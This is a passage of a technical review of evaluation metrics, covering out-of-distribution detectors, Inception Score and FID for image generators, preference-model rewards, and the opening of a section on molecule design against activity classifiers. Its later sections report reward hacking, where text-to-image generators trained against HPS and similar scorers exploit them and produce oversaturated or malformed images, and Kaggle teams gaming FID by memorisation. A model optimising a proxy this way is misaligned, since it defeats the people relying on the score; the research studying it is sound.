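Papers on detectors mostly report two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

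FPR95 and AUROC can give quite different impressions of the same change. Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against six sets of unfamiliar images. Switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, but raised the average AUROC only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six sets. The definition of FPR95 also varies. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so in OpenOOD v1.5 FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

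Neither number depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, although this largely determines whether an alarm is worth acting on. Suppose 1% of 100,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs and catches 60% of OOD ones, which corresponds to an FPR95 of 40%. It raises 600 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones, so only about 11% of its alarms are real, and it misses 400 OOD inputs. If half of the inputs were OOD, 92% of its alarms would be real. With 1% OOD, even catching all 1,000 OOD inputs would raise that share only to 17%, because the 95% threshold would still produce 4,950 false alarms.

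Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about this in 2016 and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the base rate. This measure helps only if the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test set is roughly the same as in real use, and engineers often don't know the proportion in real use.

### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure shows the classifier some unfamiliar images during training. The loss is

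$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the usual loss, $u$ is an even split across the classes and $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. The first term rewards correct labels on familiar images and the second rewards maximum uncertainty on outliers. Hein and colleagues' training on plain noise works in much the same way, with noise in place of photographs.

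Liu and colleagues devised an energy version of outlier exposure, which penalises familiar images whose energy is too high and outliers whose energy is too low. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and 80 Million Tiny Images as the source of outliers, average FPR95 fell to 8.5% with ordinary outlier exposure and to 3.3% with the energy version.

The alternative is to give the network an extra "reject" class and label the outliers with it. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the two approaches on points in a plane. The familiar data were two round clusters, and the training outliers lay just outside them. A network trained to be uncertain on the outliers became highly confident again at many points further away, whereas a network with a reject class rejected those points. In a ReLU network, some class has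 to dominate far from the data, and adding a reject class makes it possible for that class to be the correct one. Vernekar and colleagues do not guarantee that training will find this solution. Both approaches worked when they drew the outliers from the whole test area, so the reject class has an advantage only when the training outliers are confined to the area near the familiar data.

### Do detectors answer the right question?

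Li and colleagues argue that better scores won't fix these methods, because training only on familiar classes doesn't require a classifier to learn what makes an input unfamiliar. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features are from those seen in training. Logit-based detectors, such as MSP and energy, measure how uncertain the network's label prediction is. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

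For example, their network for aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. Logits can't recover the difference, since the network computes them from the same features. In a second small test, a network trained on cars and trucks was as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

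Perhaps larger networks have the right information and the detectors just use it badly. To test this, Li and colleagues ran an oracle experiment on four networks trained on ImageNet. They fitted a linear classifier to tell familiar features from unfamiliar ones, using labelled examples of both, which an ordinary detector never gets. The oracle still made errors on the harder datasets, and Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the features. That is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might have separated some of the overlap.

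The oracle also did much better than the Mahalanobis score, so the features contained information that the score wasn't using. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given unfamiliar dataset from familiar data, Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the directions that helped detect new object classes worsened detection of textures and of plants and animals. An engineer who doesn't know which kinds of unfamiliar inputs will appear therefore can't tell which directions to keep.

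Logit-based detectors can mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones and unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose even though the image is familiar. Detectors separated these photographs from a set of new object classes with an AUROC of about 0.6. Pictures of stripes belong to none of ImageNet's classes, but the networks were so confident about them that detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%, and the other logit-based scores were all above 60%.

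Li and colleagues report a similar result for language. A model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own test data, but logit-based detectors accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. This example is less convincing because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its pairs may be right if the model can label them correctly.

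They then consider the usual remedies. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their test sets, though not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. A network trained to give low confidence on a wide range of unusual images may also give low confidence on an unusual photograph of a cat.

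A reject class also depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which are like cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Another common method is to train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues object that disagreement reflects uncertainty about the parameters, which should disappear with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian method that tracks the range of plausible parameters for a network's final layer. As the training data grew, the range shrank and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single model.

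It is less clear that this happens with whole networks. More data can determine the weights of a linear final layer, but more photographs of cats and dogs don't determine how a large network treats aeroplanes. D'Amour and colleagues' networks still disagreed on a quarter of ObjectNet images after training on far more data. Ensembles may therefore remain useful for longer than the argument implies, although their members may not disagree about any particular aeroplane.

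Scale improves detection, but slowly. The largest network Li and colleagues tested, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, had an FPR95 of 45% to 56% on new object classes, compared with 77% to 82% for a ResNet-50. Even its oracle error was above 5%. Some other models improved sharply after pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet, but that version included the classes that were meant to be unfamiliar.

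Modelling the density $p(x)$ directly doesn't solve the problem either, because an input can be rare but still familiar. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar density gives −2 and 2 the same score, although values near −2 are almost always familiar. Scoring by density ranks a familiar value above an unfamiliar one 86% of the time. Scoring smaller numbers as more familiar raises this to 92%, but requires knowing which side the unfamiliar data are on.

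Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether the aim is to label changed inputs correctly or to flag them. For new classes, they consider an "anything else" class the most natural solution when engineers can collect representative examples, but they doubt this is possible for a problem like autonomous driving, where each surprise is different. They call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on what the other distribution looks like, so any such method must assume something about it, as outlier exposure and reject classes do.

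### Where detection works, and what OpenOOD v1.5 repaired

Defenders of detection can reply that a detector doesn't have to recognise everything unfamiliar to be useful. Showing this requires fair tests, and many early tests were poor. Researchers tuned detectors on the same unfamiliar images they used for the final test. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared some classes with the test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

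Zhang and colleagues used entirely different unfamiliar classes for training, tuning and testing. They also removed 1,203 images from one test set and 1,305 from another because these overlapped with the familiar classes, and excluded datasets whose images had obvious processing artefacts that marked them as unfamiliar. They tested each detector on both near-OOD and far-OOD data because earlier work had mostly used the easier far-OOD data.

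The table shows some of their AUROC results. ASH reshapes the network's internal activations before computing a score. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet because they could not easily find training outliers that didn't overlap with the test data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
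| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | – | – |

Detection is clearly possible in some of these settings, but no method was best in all of them. Outlier exposure did well on CIFAR-10 even with separate classes, but its gain was much smaller on a 200-class version of ImageNet, where it raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.833 to 0.848 and slightly lowered far-OOD AUROC. ASH did well on far-OOD images for ImageNet but was worse than plain MSP on CIFAR-10.

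Some simple changes to training also help. AugMix, which trains the classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.782 to 0.822, although its designers did not intend it for OOD detection. Another version of the benchmark adds blurred, stylised and otherwise altered images of familiar classes, which a detector should accept. All the methods performed much worse on this version.

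Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, scored images by how far their features would have to move before the classifier's label changed. Familiar images tend to need larger changes. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, their best version averaged an FPR95 of 13.8%, compared with about 50% for the best of eight existing detectors. It accepted 0.04% of house-number images as familiar, but 35% of images of outdoor and indoor scenes. On CIFAR-10, the same version averaged 29.5%, which was worse than several of the existing detectors.

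### Tuning that learns to recognise a dataset

A detector's test result can be unfair if its tuning and test images come from the same unfamiliar dataset, even when no image appears in both sets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this effect with 11 ImageNet networks and six network designs trained on CIFAR-100. They first fitted detectors on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested them on the other half, a common check against memorising individual images. They then refitted the detectors using only the benchmark's other unfamiliar datasets and tested them on the same images.

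The table gives average AUROC. "Seen" means the fit used other images from the test dataset, and "held out" means it used none. The exception is the single constant, whose "seen" figure comes from tuning on OpenOOD's designated validation set.

| What the detector fits on unfamiliar data | ImageNet, seen | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, seen | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
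| One constant | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| Weights for all internal features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On CIFAR-100, the detector that scored best on the usual check did worse on a new dataset than a detector that involved no fitting. Most of its apparent gain came from recognising the particular dataset used in that check. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the directions most useful for detecting one unfamiliar dataset can be harmful for detecting another.

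Lee and Kang explain the loss geometrically for linear detectors. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average features of the familiar images to those of unfamiliar dataset $t$, with lengths and angles adjusted for the features' covariance. A detector fitted on that dataset looks along $\Delta_t$ and gets a separation of $\|\Delta_t\|$. A detector fitted on the other datasets looks in their average direction, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, so it gets only $\|\Delta_t\|\cos\theta_t$. The difference is

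$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t).$$

The angle depends on whether the detector can use information about which familiar class an image resembles. For example, a detector might learn that pictures of textures fall near ImageNet's honeycomb class, which doesn't help it detect unfamiliar animals. Detectors that could use this information had an average cosine of 0.418, so they lost 58% of the separation. Detectors that couldn't use it averaged 0.910 and lost 9%.

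Lee and Kang gave a detector an image's distance to every class, then gave it the same distances sorted by size, which removed the information about which distance belonged to which class. Sorting cut the inflation in AUROC from 0.083 to 0.031 on ImageNet and from 0.168 to 0.068 on CIFAR-100. The number of parameters mattered much less to performance on new datasets.

Their remedy is to hold out a whole unfamiliar dataset, fit on the rest, and repeat this for each dataset in turn. They also found that choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation data caused no measurable inflation, which supports that part of current practice.

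### A familiar class labelled as unfamiliar

A mistake in building the test set can also make a good detector score badly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector tested on scanned documents, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The test used memos as the unfamiliar class because they resemble the other documents. But the network had trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents included them. The detector therefore correctly treated memos as familiar, and the test counted this as a failure.

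After Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector's AUROC on memos rose to 0.911. This leave-class-out protocol is the safest correction, but it requires training a new network for each class tested, so Balachandran also looked for a way to find leaks with less computation.

The test compares ordinary detectors with a linear classifier that is given labelled examples of the supposedly unfamiliar class. If the linear classifier separates the class almost perfectly but the detectors do badly, the class may have leaked into the familiar data. In experiments with known answers, the test flagged 18 of 20 leaked cases and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean ones. Removing the suspect class from the detector's familiar sample, without retraining the network, was a more reliable check.

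Most image benchmarks don't seem to have this problem. Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets and got only one warning, for a CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10. The warning was a false alarm, since the two datasets are hard to tell apart.

In the corrected tests, detectors still missed information that the features contained. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, a linear classifier with labels reached an AUROC of 0.882, while the best of three detectors without labels reached 0.595. No leak explains this difference, so it supports Li and colleagues' argument that familiar data alone often don't show which features distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

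### Rankings that change with the familiar data

Even a sound benchmark may not identify the best detector for a different job. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors on 17 datasets of familiar inputs. These detectors use scores from models like CLIP for how well an image matches each class name. Every detector had an FPR95 of 89% or higher on at least one dataset. In a related comparison, changing only the underlying model changed which detector did best in 7 of 13 settings.

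The explanation is similar to the difference between MSP and energy. De la Jara and colleagues call the strength of the best match the level, and the amount by which it exceeds the average match the sharpness. A detector called MCM uses softmax, so adding the same amount to every match doesn't change its score. This means it measures sharpness but not level. MaxLogit uses only the best match, so it measures level.

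MCM had a lower FPR95 than MaxLogit on ImageNet (60% versus 73%) but a higher one on a dataset of 200 bird species (23% versus 2%). A bird photograph probably matches many of the species names fairly well, so its best match is strong but doesn't stand out.

De la Jara and colleagues propose checking both. Their method converts the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among familiar images, then uses the lowest of the three, so one suspicious result is enough to reject an image. On five standard tasks, this lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. The gap between the best and worst of five detectors fell from 29.9 percentage points to 3.3, so the choice of detector mattered much less. When one of the signals is noisy, the method can reject images that the original detector would have correctly accepted.

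They recommend that researchers report the worst result across datasets as well as the average, and that users retest a detector whenever they change the familiar data or the model. An engineer who picks the top detector from an ImageNet leaderboard for use on satellite images has very little evidence that it will work.

### Inputs optimised to look familiar

All these benchmarks use unfamiliar images collected without trying to fool the detector. Repeated attempts can defeat a detector, just as they exposed the rare quirk in the cat classifier. If a detector accepts only 1% of unfamiliar images, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

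A search that can follow the detector's gradient needs much less luck. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), a survey, defines a robust detector as one whose answer stays correct under any small change to the input. If $g(x) = 1$ means "familiar" and $\delta$ is the change, this requires

$$g(x+\delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in-distribution,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

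The attacks resemble those on ordinary classifiers, except that the search follows the gradient of the detector's score instead of the classifier's loss.

Detectors that do well on ordinary images have done very badly on images optimised to fool them. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), a detector called ODIN, which relies on low confidence, caught more than 78% of unmodified unfamiliar images but missed 97.4% of optimised ones in one setting. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) found that small changes to the pixels could make detectors, including those based on CLIP, mistake unfamiliar images for familiar ones and vice versa. Ensembles of detectors and a variant of the Mahalanobis score were harder to fool, but both were still vulnerable.

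The main defence is to include such attacks in training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, trained networks on familiar images and outliers, both altered to cause mistakes. They report that this method, ALOE, improved the AUROC of detectors under attack by 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.59% on CIFAR-100. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that earlier defences still fail when the attack targets the whole detection system. It proposes training a detector against unfamiliar examples from a generator network, along with altered familiar images and a small set of real outliers.

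These defences cover small changes to existing images, because the definition of robustness limits the size of $\delta$. A search that builds an image from scratch, like the one that produced Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, has no such limit.

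## Scoring generated images with a classifier

An image generator turns random numbers, sometimes along with a class label or a caption, into pictures. There is no list of correct pictures to grade it against. One of the leading designs in 2016 was the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real. A GAN doesn't calculate the probability of a given photograph, so researchers couldn't test it on held-out photographs either.

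In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to tell generated images from CIFAR-10 photographs. The workers were right 78.7% of the time, while the researchers were right over 95% of the time. Workers also became much better at spotting fakes after feedback on their mistakes, so the measured quality of a generator depended on who judged it and whether they had received feedback. The paper proposed using Inception, an ImageNet classifier, to score generated images automatically.

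### The Inception Score

For each generated image $x$, Inception gives a probability $p(y \mid x)$ to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The average of these probabilities over all the generated images is $p(y)$. The Inception Score is

$$\text{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big),$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, rewrite its logarithm as

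$$\ln \text{IS} = H(y) - H(y \mid x),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the images are spread evenly over the classes, and the second is small when Inception is confident about each image. The score therefore rewards variety and recognisable objects. A generator that makes the same perfect dog every time gets the minimum score of 1, because $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(y)$ are identical.

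Suppose a generator makes 1,000 images, and Inception assigns each to a different class with 100% confidence. Every class then has an average probability of 1/1,000, so each image contributes a divergence of $\ln 1000$ and the score is 1,000, the maximum. The formula doesn't use real images, so 1,000 fooling images could get this score, which is much higher than typical photographs get. Barratt and Sharma measured a score of only about 64 for ImageNet's validation images, partly because Inception is unsure about many of them.

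Salimans and colleagues had some evidence that the Inception Score tracked image quality. Workers told generated images from real ones with 78.7% accuracy, which fell to 71.4% when they saw only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score. But Salimans and colleagues called the score a "rough guide" for evaluating models trained on some other criterion, and warned that optimising it directly would produce adversarial examples.

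Barratt and Sharma confirmed this by starting from random pixels, taking 100 small gradient steps to raise the probability of one class, then doing the same for the next class, and so on. The resulting images scored 986, while the best published scores at the time were around 10. When they started from the output of a GAN instead, the images scored 900 and looked no more natural than the GAN's original output.

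They also found problems that don't require an attack. Three versions of Inception with nearly equal accuracy, between 75.6% and 77.7%, gave the same CIFAR-10 photographs scores from 9.7 to 11.2. This difference is large enough to account for many claimed advances. CIFAR-10 was the most common test set for the score, even though Inception was trained on ImageNet's classes. The ten labels it gave CIFAR-10 images most often included "milk can" and "fox squirrel". The average entropy of its predictions on CIFAR-10 photographs was 4.7 bits, which is closer to the 6.5 bits for random pixels than to the 2.0 bits for ImageNet photographs.

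Barratt and Sharma illustrate the underlying problem with two classes of numbers that follow overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The best possible classifier is unsure near 0 and more confident further from it. A generator that produces only enormous positive and negative numbers therefore scores higher than one that reproduces the real data exactly.

### Comparing generated images with real ones

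Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which does use real images. It takes Inception's 2,048 internal features just before the class scores and fits a multivariate Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated ones. With means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$,

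$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better. When Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrities with noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls, FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even improved.

FID depends only on the means and covariances of the features. With a single feature, it reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) values. If the real values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator that produces only −1 and 1, equally often, gets a perfect FID of 0.

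Inception's features are another weakness, since it learned them to tell ImageNet's classes apart. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues examined this using generated human faces in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022). ImageNet has no class for faces, and heatmaps showed that FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, which Inception had labelled as things like seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards.

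They then lowered FID without changing the generator. In the first test, they discarded generated faces until the mix of top ImageNet labels matched that of the real photographs. In the second, they generated 250,000 faces, used gradient descent to find the sampling weights that minimised FID, and drew 50,000 faces with those weights. As a check, they computed the same distance with features from CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet's labels.

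| Selection of generated faces | FID (Inception) | Same distance with CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.30 | 2.76 |
| Matched on top label | 4.70 | 2.74 |
| Weighted to minimise FID | 1.78 | 2.64 |

The faces with the largest weights had clear defects about as often as those with the smallest, though a real 66% improvement should be obvious. The search also had only five candidates for every image it kept, and could not alter any of them.

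The same thing can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN, a generator whose discriminator used a network already trained on ImageNet, matched StyleGAN2's FID on faces. But its faces were more distorted, and people had preferred StyleGAN2's. The CLIP-based distance also favoured StyleGAN2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think the discriminator had steered Projected FastGAN towards reproducing ImageNet-like details in the training photographs.

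### Attacks on the pixels, and a sturdier network

In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) optimised pixels directly. Changing each pixel of ImageNet's photographs by at most 0.01, too little for people to see, raised the FID between the altered and original photographs from 0 to 7,929. They also optimised noise images until each had nearly the same Inception features as a real photograph, and this noise had an FID of 1.05 from ImageNet. Another set of noise images, made at CIFAR-10's size to raise the Inception Score, scored 95, compared with 11.5 for real CIFAR-10 photographs.

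Their remedy, R-FID, keeps the formula but replaces Inception with an adversarially trained copy. With the more robust of two such copies, the 0.01 attack produced a distance of only 4.5. Distances from different networks aren't directly comparable, but Alfarra and colleagues also measured R-FID for random noise, which gave 16.7 at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 198 at 0.4. The 0.01 attack therefore raised R-FID less than mild noise did. A 0.03 attack still produced 265, more than the heaviest noise they tried, so the more robust network makes a larger attack necessary but doesn't make the measure safe. These attacks gave good images bad scores, so the results don't show whether someone trying to win a ranking could get good scores for bad images.

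### A competition won by copying

A generator can also get an excellent FID by returning its training photographs. Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021, *On Training Sample Memorization*) expected contestants to try this in a public competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. The task was to train on 20,579 photographs and then generate 10,000 pictures of dogs, with nine hours of computing time and no internet access. The top five teams would each win $2,000, and 924 teams sent in more than 11,000 submissions.

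The organisers multiplied FID by a penalty for copying. They first computed a memorisation distance,

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{t}\big(1 - |\cos(g_i, t)|\big),$$

where $g_1, \dots, g_n$ are the feature vectors of the generated images and $t$ runs over those of the training images. This is the average distance from a generated image to its nearest training image, based on the angle between their features. If $s$ was below a threshold, the penalty was about $1/s$, so a distance of 0.1 made the FID ten times worse. Otherwise the penalty was 1. They called the result the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance (MiFID).

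The contestants saw a public score based on Inception, but a private score decided the prizes. The private score used a different network, NASNet, and additional dog photographs. The organisers kept its details vague to stop teams from fitting their submissions to it. They chose NASNet because it most clearly separated submissions that relied on copying from honest ones.

Many teams copied anyway. Some submitted cropped or blended training photographs. The most sophisticated teams built a "memorization GAN", which looked like an ordinary GAN. They trained its discriminator only to recognise the training photographs, then trained the generator to reproduce them one by one. Such models had some of the best FIDs in the contest. MiFID detected most of the copying but not all of it, so the organisers also manually reviewed the code of the top 1,000 submissions and let teams appeal penalties.

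Among 500 honest submissions, FID and memorisation distance still correlated above 0.95, so models with better FIDs generally made images closer to the training photographs. Some correlation is natural, because a good dog picture resembles other dog pictures. Bai and colleagues argue that this resemblance doesn't explain why the correlation stayed high among the top 100 submissions, whose quality people could barely tell apart.

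### Newer measures, and generators trained against them

FID is still standard. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), a typical example, reports FID, the Inception Score, and a Fréchet distance based on DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reviews the alternatives. A 2023 comparison found that DINOv2 features match human judgments of modern generators better than Inception features do. Other measures, such as KID and CMMD, avoid FID's assumption that features follow a Gaussian distribution. Precision and recall measure image quality and coverage of the real data separately.

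Changing the network doesn't fix the problems with the formula. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) finds the DINOv2 distance only a bit more reliable than FID. In one comparison, the generator with the better DINOv2 distance scored worse on the paper's own measure, Chamfer distance, for both fidelity (60.66 against 58.00, where lower is better) and coverage (54.09 against 53.91). The gap in coverage is tiny, and the example counts against the DINOv2 distance only if Chamfer distance is the better measure.

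For years researchers used FID only to compare finished models, because a reliable estimate needs around 50,000 images, too many to process at every training step. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on FID directly by keeping running statistics from recent images and computing gradients only for the latest batch of about 1,000. Their generator reached an FID of 0.72 on ImageNet, where lower is better. Real validation photographs score 1.68 against the training photographs, so by this measure the generated images are more realistic than real ones, although people can still easily tell them apart.

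Training this way improved the pictures, but models trained on newer feature networks often looked better than the model with the best FID. Yang and colleagues therefore measure how far a generator's images are from the training data, divide that by the same distance for validation photographs, and average the ratio over six networks. A ratio of 1 means the images are as close to the training data as real photographs are. The best model they trained scored 1.89, whereas on Inception alone an FID of 0.72 corresponds to a ratio of 0.43.

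Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *AdvFD* that continuing such training from 50,000 to 75,000 steps improved one generator's Inception ratio by 29.4% but worsened its CLIP ratio, which the training didn't use, by 8.5%. They also froze a generator and learned a single noise pattern to add to all its images. The noise was clearly visible, yet it lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

To remedy this, Gao and colleagues add a feature network that keeps learning. The generator is trained to reduce the distance between real and generated images in this network's features, and the network is then trained to increase it. Making all the features larger would increase the distance trivially, since multiplying them by $c$ multiplies the distance by $c^2$. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of real images always have about the same spread. They report cleaner images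 and smaller distances on networks not used in training. The added network resembles a GAN's discriminator, which FID had replaced for scoring images but which has the advantage of adapting to new exploits by the generator.

### Preference scorers as rewards

Text-to-image generators are often trained against a different kind of scorer. HPS, PickScore and ImageReward learn from people's preferences between images, much as reward models for text do. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro against HPS, against an object detector, and against a model that checks whether the image fits the caption.

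Each reward improved the measures most like itself and worsened others. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their captions less well, and the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. Training on the object detector pushed the generator toward simple scenes with one obvious object. Under every reward, including HPS and the detector combined, the generator produced malformed objects, such as duplicated limbs or a human body merged with a bear's head.

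The scorers did little to discourage defects. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images with the same caption, one with visible defects and one without. Eight existing scorers rated the clean image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, counting ties as half. The object detector gave equal scores to 143 of the pairs. A new scorer, ArtifactReward, reached 80%. It asks a vision-language model whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, using a question refined by an automatic search on a small labelled set.

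Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training made the larger Janus-Pro's images more realistic. On a benchmark graded by GPT-4o, HPS training alone lowered the model's realism score from 0.547 to 0.475 while raising its aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653. With ArtifactReward added, realism rose to 0.661 and the aesthetic score fell to 0.582. For the smaller Janus-Pro, HPS training alone raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452, so training on a flawed scorer can still help a weak generator.

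Others have seen similar failures. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports that the training reward and PickScore, which wasn't used in training, rose together at first, but then PickScore levelled off or fell. The generator had started adding unrequested people and drifting towards an anime style. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising after image quality collapsed at around step 160.

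*Pref-GRPO* attributes much of this to how the training uses the scores. A common method generates several images for each caption, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.700 and 0.702 then become −1 and 1, as would 0.2 and 0.9, so a meaningless difference can affect the generator as much as a real one. The paper proposes rewarding images for winning pairwise comparisons instead. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) perturbs the images and the model weights during training, so that the generator follows gradients that are harder to exploit.

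### Is a flawed score good enough for ordinary use?

Most of these failures involve optimising for the score, and a measure may rank ordinary models well when nobody is doing that. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues largely accept this about FID. They write that high values reliably indicate failed training, and that FID is dependable for following a training run or comparing settings of the same model. Their evidence is the experience of people who had together trained over 10,000 generators. They trust FID less for comparing different designs, because one may happen to reproduce ImageNet-like details better. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) also defends automatic measures as reproducible and often the only option when large human studies are impractical.

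But ordinary use also involves some optimisation. Researchers choose settings and decide which models to publish partly by FID, and Yang and colleagues compare this to a field performing gradient descent on one number. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) cites a case in which the setting with the lowest FID produced the worst individual images according to ImageReward. ImageReward is also fallible, but the case casts doubt on the claim that FID is safe for tuning.

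The dog competition gives an idea of how precise these scores are. Over all the final submissions, the rankings by Inception and by NASNet were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.93. Among the top 500 honest submissions, though, entries moved an average of 95 places between the two rankings, and only one was in the top five of both. Bai and colleagues point out that papers often claim a new record based on an improvement of less than 5%.

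## Molecules designed to satisfy an activity classifier

Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein and changing what it does. To find out whether a molecule does this, chemists usually have to make it and test it, which is slow and expensive. They therefore train classifiers on molecules already tested against the protein, and use the predictions to decide what to make next. In goal-directed generation, the classifier also helps to invent the molecules. A generator proposes a batch, the classifier scores how likely each molecule is to be active, and the generator uses the scores to propose the next batch.

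The same kind of search produced Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images, but its failures are harder to see in molecules. Anyone can tell that an abstract blue and orange pattern is not a starfish. A chemist can recognise some absurd molecules on sight, but can't tell by looking whether a reasonable-looking one will block a protein.

### Two classifiers that the search never sees

Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization*, looked for these failures without synthesizing any molecules. From ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity, they took data on the proteins EGFR (a target of cancer drugs), JAK2 (an enzyme) and DRD2 (a dopamine receptor). They split each protein's data into two halves with the same proportion of active molecules, then trained three classifiers.

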